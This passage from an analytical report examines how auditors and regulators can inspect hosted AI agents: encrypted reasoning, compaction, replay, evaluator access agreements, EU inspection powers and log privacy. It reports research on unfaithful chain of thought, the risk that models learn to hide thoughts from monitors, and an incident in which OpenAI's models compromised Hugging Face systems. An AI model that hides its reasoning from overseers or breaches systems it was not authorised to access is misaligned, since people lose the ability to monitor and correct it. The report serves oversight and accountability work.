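| Where it works | The same organisation and model family, but not a less capable model | Certain Claude models; for the newest, only the same or a linked account | Not with another provider's model |

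According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company uses a separate model to summarize a model's reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. The summary an auditor reads is therefore one model's account of another's reasoning. For safety, the service may also return parts of the reasoning only in encrypted form.

Running the harness on one's own machine does not give access to the agent's reasoning. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, looked for the reasoning in Claude Code's local session logs and found a 600-character signature with no text. "Not authentic" is too harsh, since the documentation says that the output is a summary. But an employer could easily keep these logs for years, believing that they contained the agent's reasoning.

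A deployer that needs the raw text of a model's reasoning can run a model with downloadable weights. OpenAI explains how to handle the raw reasoning of its open-weight models in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, and notes there that its hosted models do not offer raw reasoning for now.

The providers give reasons for withholding reasoning. OpenAI lists the limits on reusing encrypted reasoning among its safeguards against *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. Anthropic says summarizing the reasoning prevents misuse, and leaving out the summaries lets the answer start sooner. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it also argued that hidden reasoning is more useful for safety monitoring. If customers could read the reasoning, the company would have to train the model to keep it presentable, and the model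 might learn to leave out the thoughts that monitors look for.

The distillation argument is reasonable for a service with many thousands of customers, since full reasoning from a strong model is valuable training material. It is much weaker when applied to an auditor who reads one run under a duty of confidentiality. The monitoring argument is also compatible with giving such an auditor access, as long as the company does not train the model to please auditors.

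### What retained state is worth

Agents would probably perform much worse if they discarded their hidden state after every step, though oversight would be simpler. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and left it with a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction, and the score rose to 38.3% with about a sixth as many output tokens.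 OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI tested its own model in its own harness and does not report a separate score for each setting. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that different settings for different providers could make comparisons uneven (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). He considered this acceptable if the providers reported the settings and costs clearly.

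ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later made a similar comparison in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting, and 98.6% with a harness that kept encrypted reasoning and used compaction. The cost fell from about $26,000 to $17,000. The standard harness let the model choose which visible notes to carry forward, so the comparison is close to one between readable notes and opaque state.

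These results are good evidence that retaining state helps agents, at least in long puzzle games. They do not show that encrypting the state helps, because neither test compared encrypted state with a readable copy of the same information, which might have worked equally well. A rule against retaining reasoning could therefore make agents considerably worse, but a rule giving auditors access to that reasoning need not affect performance.

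Even visible notes can be hard to follow. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it invented, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The analysts could work out the meaning by watching the game, but an auditor of a recruitment agent might have to interpret similar notes about 400 people.

### What written reasoning can prove

GPT-5.6 Sol played worse on ARC-AGI-3 without its stored reasoning, which suggests that stored reasoning affects what a model does next. The reasoning may still be an incomplete or inaccurate explanation of any particular action.

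In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention hints more or less often. But the researchers could read the full reasoning, and a customer who sees only a summary has less information.

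Reasoning can also mislead a reader who does not know how the harness was set up. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol "didn't appear too bright" when its staff first examined the model's attempts at the puzzles. The model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. The staff later traced much of the confusion to the harness, which had been deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

If the model's reasoning for application 287 quoted the applicant's licence number, that would be strong evidence that the second attachment had reached the model, which is unlikely to have guessed the number. It would also contradict event 5 in the log, which shows only one file. If the reasoning mentioned only a CV, it would be consistent with event 5, though the file store's record would be better evidence.

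A complaint of discrimination is harder to resolve. If the agent's reasoning mentioned the applicant's nationality as a drawback, the employer would have something serious to explain. But nationality could have influenced the decision even if the reasoning never mentioned it, just as the hints influenced answers without appearing in the reasoning. Reading the reasoning therefore can't rule out discrimination. A better test is to change the applicant's nationality, leave everything else the same, and run the decision again.

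### Snapshots and replay

To rerun a decision, an investigator needs a *snapshot*, a copy of the agent's state at one moment. For application 287, the snapshot would contain the context, retrieved memories, files, permission rules, pending tasks and software versions as they stood just before event 6, in which the model produced the rejection.

The investigator can use the snapshot in two ways. *Playback* passes the recorded model outputs and tool results through the same version of the harness again. No model runs, so the harness should behave as it did before, unless it depends on something outside the recording such as the time of day. Playback can show whether the permission rule really would have let the rejection through. *Rerunning* sends the saved context to the model and asks for a new answer, which may differ from the original for several reasons:

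- A model draws each token at random from a range of likely ones. Developers used to reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic's current models reject any value other than the default. Even without random draws, small differences in how servers group their calculations can change an answer.
- The provider may have withdrawn the model. OpenAI's reference pages, for example, give 28 September 2026 as the announced shutdown date for one old version.
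- The encrypted reasoning may not load. OpenAI removes it when another organisation sends it, so an auditor would have to work through the recruitment company's account.
- The outside world may have changed. The applicant database now lists application 287 as rejected, and a model that looked it up would see that.

A rerun that produces "advance" therefore doesn't prove that someone falsified the log, and a rerun that produces "reject" doesn't prove that the output has the same cause as before.

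Repeated reruns are more informative. Suppose the investigator runs the decision 20 times with the single file from event 5 and 20 times with both attachments. If the model rejects the applicant in every run of the first set and none of the second, the missing file very probably decided the outcome. Some uncertainty remains, as it does when sampling a log, because a model that rejected the complete application 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing no rejections in 20 independent runs.

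The providers' safeguards allow some of these experiments and obstruct others. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes encrypted reasoning if anything before it has been edited. Anthropic makes a similar check on its newest models and may reject the whole request. An investigator can still replace the file result in event 5, because the reasoning from earlier turns came before the edit and remains valid. But if the investigator corrected the screening instructions at the start of the run, all the later reasoning would fail the check. The rerun would then have different instructions and also lack that reasoning, and the investigator could not tell which change had affected the result. OpenAI's service can at least report which reasoning it removed and why, and the investigator should save that report.

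Reruns can also do harm if they are connected to the real systems. For example, one might send the applicant a second refusal. Liu therefore recommends that tools which change shared records be repeatable without duplicating their effects. For an investigation, it is safer to disconnect the agent from the real systems and have the tools return their recorded results. If the model makes a call that it did not make the first time, there will be no recorded result to return. The investigator then has to stop or invent one, and should note which they did.

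### Should compaction summaries be readable records?

In a report for the United Nations University, Liu proposes that institutions keep the output of compaction as a record under their usual retention rules, and that buyers require summaries that people can inspect in a format not tied to one vendor. If a provider returns only an encrypted item, Liu says the harness should record at least which model and prompt configuration produced it.

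Keeping the compacted output is sensible and should take little storage, since compaction is meant to shrink the history. But an encrypted item is useful only while the provider still accepts it, which may not be long enough for a complaint to reach a regulator. The original messages are more valuable. A retention rule should cover them as a record of what happened, along with the compacted version, which shows what the model still had to work with.

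Liu's minimum record for encrypted items includes too little. It gives the model and prompt configuration used for compaction, but not which part of the history was replaced. The harness could easily add the first and last events covered, the reason compaction started, and a hash of the item. For application 112, these details would at least show that the missing turn was among those the service had compacted.

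The readable-format proposal is more demanding. Anthropic's readable summaries show that a provider can design compaction differently, although Liu calls the opacity a structural defect that cannot be patched. The Agent Client Protocol, an open protocol between coding agents and editors, may also support readable summaries. Its *Session compaction* proposes an optional field for an unencrypted summary that should "faithfully represent the retained summary".

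The difficult part is ensuring that the readable text is faithful to what the model receives, because a provider could send the model an encrypted item and show the customer a separate text that omits something important. Before relying on the text, an auditor would need the provider to show that both came from the same material, or would need to test whether the model makes similar decisions with each. A buyer can avoid the problem by requiring the model to use the readable summary itself, though it is unclear from the ARC-AGI-3 results whether this would reduce performance.

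The recruitment company can also solve much of the problem by having its own software summarise the history. *Compaction*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a testing tool that can tell a model to save important content to memory before compaction. Anthropic's example code lets a developer compact the history after a set number of customer-support tickets. A screening product could do the same after every 25 applications, once the agent had written a full reason for each decision into the employer's database.

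OpenAI is moving away from this kind of control. It has deprecated custom instructions for its separate compaction function, and warns that using the results with newer models can cause the service to drop later reasoning. A customer that cannot tell the service to preserve the reasons for rejections should record them before compaction. The database entry for application 112 would then include the rule the agent had applied to the neighbouring region's licence, and the employer could correct that rule before the agent reached application 251.

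## Inspection by auditors, investigators and regulators

An outsider needs *audit access* to make the platform provider decrypt the item that holds the reason for rejecting application 112. Audit access is the right and the practical means to examine logs, state, configuration or models. Auditors usually get it by agreement with the company, while regulators can demand it by law.

### The terms of an audit

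Suppose the recruitment-software company receives several complaints, invites an auditor to examine run 5521 and announces that the auditor has "full access". That phrase means little until the two sides agree on what the auditor may see, for how long and with what tools, and on who chooses the sample, who may publish and who pays.

An auditor who sees only the transcript would learn that the file tool returned one attachment, but not which harness build was running or who had switched off the approval step. Auditors also need time to follow up on questions raised by their early findings. If they begin to suspect the file tool on the second day of a two-day visit, they will not have time to obtain the file store's own record. Tools matter just as much, because an auditor who may only scroll through records on a company laptop cannot search 400 applications for the same fault or rerun a decision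 20 times with and without the missing attachment.

The choice of sample can decide the result. If the fault affected ten of the 400 applications and the auditor examined 20 at random, the chance of including at least one of the ten would be about 40%. That figure would not apply if the company chose the 20, because it could leave out every case it knew to be awkward. The auditor also needs the right to ask for particular cases, such as application 287.

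A company's control over publication ranges from a veto over the whole report to a right to remove confidential details. It also matters whether the auditor may tell readers that something is missing. In the forum post *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator complains that evaluators currently have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. This puts the burden on the evaluators, who know less than the company about what it considers secret.

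Companies pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone does not rule out an honest audit. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with the company. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose the nature of their access and the broader terms of the arrangement.

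### Three levels of access to a model

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access and match each to a standard named in the code. The matching is their own interpretation, and they expect it to need revision as practice changes.

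| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| The model | Queries and outputs, including written reasoning; versions without training to refuse | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, and the probability of each output token | Also the model's internal activations and gradients |
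| The deployed system | System prompt, tools and permissions | Also non-public settings for tools and data access | Also the design of the harness |
| The company's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

At Level 1, an auditor of the screening agent could submit invented applications, change one detail such as the applicant's nationality, and compare the decisions. The system prompt would show whether the recruitment company had told the model to send doubtful cases to a recruiter, and the auditor could test how often the model complied. These tests do not examine the model's internal workings, so they can miss behaviour that appears only with unusual inputs.

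Level 2 would make some of those tests much more precise. Besides counting rejections across reruns, the auditor could use token probabilities to see how likely the model was to write "reject" at the point of decision. That probability would apply only to the reasoning before that point, so the auditor would still need several runs, but each would give a probability instead of just a yes or no. The tool settings might also show that someone had configured the file tool to return a single attachment.

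Level 3 adds the design of the harness, including how it builds prompts and manages the loop. An auditor could find out how compaction treats instructions and whether the harness filters what it retrieves. Access to activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it runs, could help test whether the model represents an applicant's nationality even when its written reasoning never mentions it. A positive result would not prove that nationality changed the decision. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such internal methods on a closed commercial model.

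The levels suit models better than agents. Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack, where the model's internals are the most valuable thing to obtain and the hardest. An investigator of application 287 would care far more about the harness, but its design becomes available only at the highest level, along with internals the investigator could do without. Companies can offer different levels in different respects, however, so a regulator could ask for Level 3 information about the deployed system and accept Level 1 access to the model.

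A bigger gap is that none of the levels covers the records of a customer's run. An evaluator with Level 3 access could study the model in depth and still have no right to see event 5, in which one file came back. Access to the logs and state of particular runs needs a separate provision.

The code would also give evaluators more time than they have had in the past. It treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, whereas Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can usually run only tests they already have, and they rarely have time to design one for the particular system or find out why a test failed.

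### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of an outside inquiry into agents is the investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sent two staff members and contracted a third investigator from the research organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

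The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI does not give to customers, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI staff answered questions. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

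The three investigators could not have done the work without the credits. To read 1,300 transcripts in six days, each of them would have had to finish about 72 a day, and the transcripts were extremely long. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. An investigator with the same right to see the transcripts but no budget for running models would have learned much less.

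Money does not always solve this problem. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack but reported that commercial models refused to analyse them, probably because attack logs are full of malicious commands and a model's safeguards may not be able to tell an investigator from an attacker. An access agreement could provide a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, which Charnock and colleagues include at Level 1. Otherwise, investigators may have to run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, which would also avoid sharing the logs with another supplier.

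OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, although the two sides had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms. METR's private report had used more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

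METR calls OpenAI "very forthcoming", and the course of the inquiry supports this. The original plan was a single two-day visit. When METR raised questions in its first report about how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back. When METR noted in its second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a broader set of transcripts.

Even so, the terms excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's investigation of itself and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could describe what the models had done in the chosen period, but could not judge whether the company had missed earlier warnings or whether its remedies were likely to work. A regulator would probably most want to know those two things. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check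 its claims.

OpenAI assembled the transcripts, and METR acknowledges that a small part of the relevant activity was missing. Transcripts can also be inaccurate, so an inquiry should compare them with outside records where it can. Under the same arrangement, the screening agent's platform provider would choose which of the 400 applications counted as relevant, and the auditor could only ask for more.

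### From a pilot to access like an employee's

Earlier in the year, METR had tested a broader arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies rather than single models, and examined whether agents working inside them could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

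The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR describes as a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. They could still redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved non-public information for the report, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

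METR's October 2026 proposal, summarised in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, starts from the questions the public needs answered. One part would assess alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developer intended. It would examine the developer's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding evidence of something worse. The other parts would assess whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI.

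Answering the alignment questions requires different evidence from the pilot's. An evaluator can test a finished model through an interface, but would need to know how it was trained, and what incidents occurred during training, to judge whether it had been taught to hide a fault. Similarly, if the recruitment company had responded to complaints about its screening product by instructing the model never to mention licences in its reasons, the current version might pass its tests. An evaluator would need the record of earlier complaints and changes to find out what had happened.

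In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

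The first results show how much publication terms matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that most of the support for the conclusions is missing, but they cannot check it.

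By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the new arrangement.

| Engagement in 2026 | What METR could examine | The company's control over publication |
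|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies | Internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information | Could redact, or withdraw silently; could not veto the report |
| Incident at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, a large set of messages, and staff | Could redact; METR could describe the scope and terms |
| Review of part of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report alone | Could redact or veto; did neither |
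| AI research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence; METR could disclose this |

Heavy use of a right to redact may do more damage than a veto that a company never uses. Deeper access gives an evaluator more material that the company will not want published, so the public may be able to check only a little more even when the evaluator sees much more. An agreement could reduce this problem by listing in advance the facts that the company cannot redact. For the screening agent, these might include how many applications the fault affected, whether a person approved the rejections, and when the company found out about the fault.

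OpenAI has moved in the same direction more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen them.

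### Access that public authorities can demand

European law already gives several outsiders the right to inspect without an invitation. These rights differ considerably in who can use them, and none was written for a hosted agent that rejects job applicants.

| | Who can invoke it | Against whom | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 74 | National market surveillance authorities | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Little opportunity: in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems |
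| AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission's AI Office | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Little opportunity: the Commission's power to fine these companies dates from 2 August 2026 |
| DORA, Article 30 | Financial firms, auditors they appoint, and financial supervisors | Suppliers of technology for critical or important functions | In contracts since January 2025 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Regulators, and researchers whom a regulator has approved | Very large online platforms and search engines | Applications for non-public data since October 2025; one fine partly over access to public data |

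Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce product rules. Under Article 74, they can obtain full access to the documentation of a high-risk AI system and to the data the provider used to train, validate and test it, as far as their work requires. To get the source code, an authority has to show that it needs the code to assess the system, and that tests and audits based on the documents and data have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

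General EU product law also lets authorities inspect without notice and obtain product samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them use both powers remotely. An inspector might therefore be able to subscribe to the screening product as an ordinary employer and submit invented applications. The company would then not be choosing the sample, but the test would show how the product works now rather than how it worked on the day of run 5521.

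The authority would request records of that day under Article 21, which requires a provider to hand over a system's automatic logs on a reasoned request, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In the recruitment case, the system provider is the recruitment-software company, but the platform provider holds most of the logs. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the recruitment-software company needs to meet its obligations. If that agreement is weak, the recruitment-software company could truthfully answer a valid request by saying that it does not have the records.

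The applicant cannot invoke any of this directly but can complain to the market surveillance authority. Under Article 77, a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can request the documentation that the Act requires. If that is not enough to establish whether discrimination took place, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. This may be the most useful power in the Act for suspected discrimination, because the people making the request know what discrimination in hiring looks like.

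Article 92 applies to the company that supplies the model. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when documents are not enough to judge whether its provider complies with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The recruitment company could lodge a complaint with the AI Office as a business that builds on the model. But Article 92 covers models, and it is unclear whether a compaction service or a hosted harness counts as part of one. The AI Office is also unlikely to act on a risk like the wrongful rejection of an electrician.

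### Inspection rights that follow the contract

Article 30 of DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, applies when a bank or insurer uses an outside technology service for a critical or important function. The contract must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, including the right to copy relevant documents on site. The supplier must cooperate fully, and other contract terms must not limit these rights in practice. Technical standards adopted in 2025 require subcontractors that support such functions to grant the same rights.

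This design addresses the weakness in the recruitment case, where each firm can pass responsibility to the next. If a bank used an agent on a hosted service to approve payments, the bank's auditor could go to the platform provider as well as to the software company in between. Screening job applicants would probably not count as a critical or important function, so DORA would not help even an applicant rejected by a bank.

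In practice, a large cloud company cannot host separate inspection teams from thousands of customers. DORA therefore lets the parties agree on alternative forms of assurance when an inspection would affect other customers' rights, and firms may pool their audits or rely partly on certificates. Pooling also lets small firms share specialists whom none could afford alone. Certificates are weaker, because a certificate that a provider manages its servers properly would contain no information about run 5521.

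The EU's financial supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 critical technology providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisor in charge of each provider can request information, investigate and inspect premises. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. Several of these companies also host AI agents, so supervisors may gain experience with hosted agents in finance before any authority gains it in hiring.

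### Researchers' access to platforms

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator, called a digital services coordinator, decides which researchers get access to platforms' non-public data. The article applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to the regulator for data that would help them study serious risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

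The regulator therefore decides who investigates and which questions justify access, both of which OpenAI decided for the METR inquiry. Publication is also a duty, whereas evaluators have to negotiate it in their agreements.

The Commission adopted the detailed rules only in July 2025, and researchers could not apply for non-public data until 29 October that year. The clearest enforcement so far has involved a simpler right, access to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. The case shows that a platform can resist for years before being penalised, even when the law is fairly clear.

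Article 40 would not normally apply to a recruitment product, because its threshold of 45 million monthly users is far larger than the product's market. A regulator could still use the procedure as a model and approve independent researchers to study rejections across many employers. This might reveal a fault that no single complaint would expose, such as the lost second attachment, where each rejected electrician would see only one unexplained refusal.

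### Whether voluntary access is enough

Relying on invitations has some advantages. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the end of the period they examined, while memories were fresh and OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. A regulator would first have had to establish its powers, write a reasoned request and perhaps defend it. The investigators also asked for things they could not have named at the start, and a company that saw them as opponents might have supplied only what a legal request listed. According to METR, three-week exercises inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 each found new weaknesses in the companies' systems for monitoring their own agents. METR's president later testified about the July incident to a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), so voluntary access can also inform lawmakers.

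The state of the science is another argument for flexibility. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. A law that specified the tests now would probably choose the wrong ones. But Cotra, who was one of the investigators at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, concludes that the evidence should be public, because safety standards cannot develop from judgments that outsiders have to take on trust. Redactions as extensive as Anthropic's are hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

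Critics reply that a company can withdraw whatever it grants voluntarily. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. On the last point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Similar ties to a client might require an accountant to step aside.

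METR's reports partly support this criticism. In the pilot, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. During the OpenAI inquiry, the investigators considered that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases. Financial auditors face similar pressure, but a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another, while an AI company that stops inviting evaluators may face only bad publicity.

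Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive about usefulness. METR does not depend on the companies for money, since it accepts no payment for these assessments and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It found real weaknesses, and it told readers when a company had removed the evidence. It also did not present itself as the kind of check Gyges has in mind. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. A government would be mistaken to treat such work as a substitute for inspection. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, found that even among supporters of outside evaluation, questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of their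 science.

Companies also grant voluntary access only when they have a reason to. The largest AI developers are under intense public pressure, and a few well-funded evaluators are eager to work with them. A medium-sized recruitment-software company has neither, and evaluators concerned with catastrophic risks have little reason to spend six days investigating a lost attachment. Most deployed agents will realistically go uninspected unless someone has the legal power to inspect them.

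A legal power to inspect can coexist with the invitations. Evaluators working by agreement can discover which records matter and which tests are informative, and regulators can then require those records from companies that would not volunteer them. For hiring, DORA's approach looks the most promising. Every contract in the chain would have to let the employer, its auditor and the regulator inspect the next company along. The regulator would choose the sample and could publish any refusal. An auditor investigating application 112 could then ask the platform provider directly to decrypt the item.

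## Privacy, confidentiality and how long logs are kept

Agent logs often expose more personal data than an auditor needs. An ordinary server log might record that somebody opened a file, but an agent's transcript can contain the file itself. If an auditor gets the platform provider to decrypt the item that holds the reason for rejecting application 112, that item may also contain details of up to 249 other applicants.

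The transcript of run 5521 would hold CVs, licence numbers and the phone numbers of referees who never dealt with the employer. It might include the employer's salary limits, or a password that a tool returned by mistake. If the agent noted that a two-year gap in a CV "suggests illness", the transcript would also hold a guess about someone's health, a kind of information that European and British law protect more strictly than most personal data. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that agents may infer and use such information even when their purpose does not involve it.

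Few readers need all of this.

| Reader | What they need from run 5521 | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant 287 | The files the agent received, its reason, whether a person reviewed the decision, and who can correct it | Everything about the other 399 applicants |
| Employer | Every status change, setting change and approval, and a list of the applications the fault affected | The provider's code and other customers' records |
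| Auditor | Tool results and harness builds for all 400 applications, the compaction summary, and outside records for comparison | Names and contact details, for most tests |
| Regulator | The auditor's evidence, the originals where something is in doubt, and the firms' handling of complaints | Routine copies of applicants' files |

Discrimination is the exception in the auditor's row, because an auditor can't test whether the agent treated foreign applicants worse without knowing their nationality or something that indicates it. Deleting that information to protect the applicants would prevent the test.

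### Duties to delete and reasons to keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart share three rules that limit logs. *Data minimisation* allows an organisation to process only the personal data its purpose requires. *Storage limitation* lets it keep data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose lasts. The *right to erasure* lets people demand deletion in certain circumstances.

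None of these rules forbids a detailed log, but the employer has to state what the log is for. Handling complaints about hiring decisions is a purpose with an end date, unlike "possible future use", and the ICO says organisations should not give agents information merely because it might be useful later.

Data-protection law also gives reasons to keep records. Nannini and colleagues say recruitment agents can trigger GDPR Article 22, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. British law gives people the right to contest such decisions and ask for a human to intervene. A recruiter who reconsidered application 287 without knowing what the agent had received might correct the result without fixing the fault that caused it.

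The conflict is sharpest when one record concerns several people. Suppose applicant 31 asks the employer to erase their data. The GDPR lets the employer refuse to the extent that it needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep it. The summary in event 3 may mention applicant 31, and the model was working from that summary when it rejected application 287. Removing that mention would alter the evidence in someone else's complaint. Agent memory raises a similar problem. According to *The autonomous governance frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Freeths, it is technically difficult to remove specific data points from the kind of database that often holds such memory without making the agent less useful.

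Engineers can avoid part of the problem by encrypting each applicant's text with a separate key and building the hash chain from hashes of that text. Destroying applicant 31's key then makes that applicant's text unreadable, but the chain can still be verified. The software should also add a random value to the text before hashing it and delete that value along with the key. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry, such as a nationality, by hashing every possibility. The method does not work for a summary that combines details from 250 people, so the harness should keep applicants' details out of summaries where it can.

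Applicants sometimes want their data kept rather than erased. Under GDPR Article 18, when an organisation no longer needs someone's data but that person needs it for a legal claim, they can ask the organisation to keep it for that use only. Applicant 287 could use this right only before the employer deletes the log.

### What zero retention removes

Some providers offer *zero data retention*, under which they process a customer's requests without storing the content. According to OpenAI's developer documentation in 2025, the company by default kept logs that could include customer content for up to 30 days to detect abuse. For customers it approved for zero retention, it excluded content from these logs and did not store responses for later use.

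An agent needs its history to continue a task, so under zero retention the customer's harness has to send that history with each request. The history can include encrypted reasoning, which the provider decrypts in memory, uses and discards. In 2025, some features that depend on stored files or long-running jobs did not qualify for zero retention. Zero retention therefore suits customer-run harnesses better than fully hosted ones.

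Under zero retention, the provider keeps no copy of what the model received and returned. Dai and colleagues used such copies to confirm that their own recordings were genuine. An investigator would be unable to make that check. Billing records would probably still show the time of each call and the number of tokens processed. A low count for application 287 might suggest that only one attachment had reached the model, but it would not show which one.

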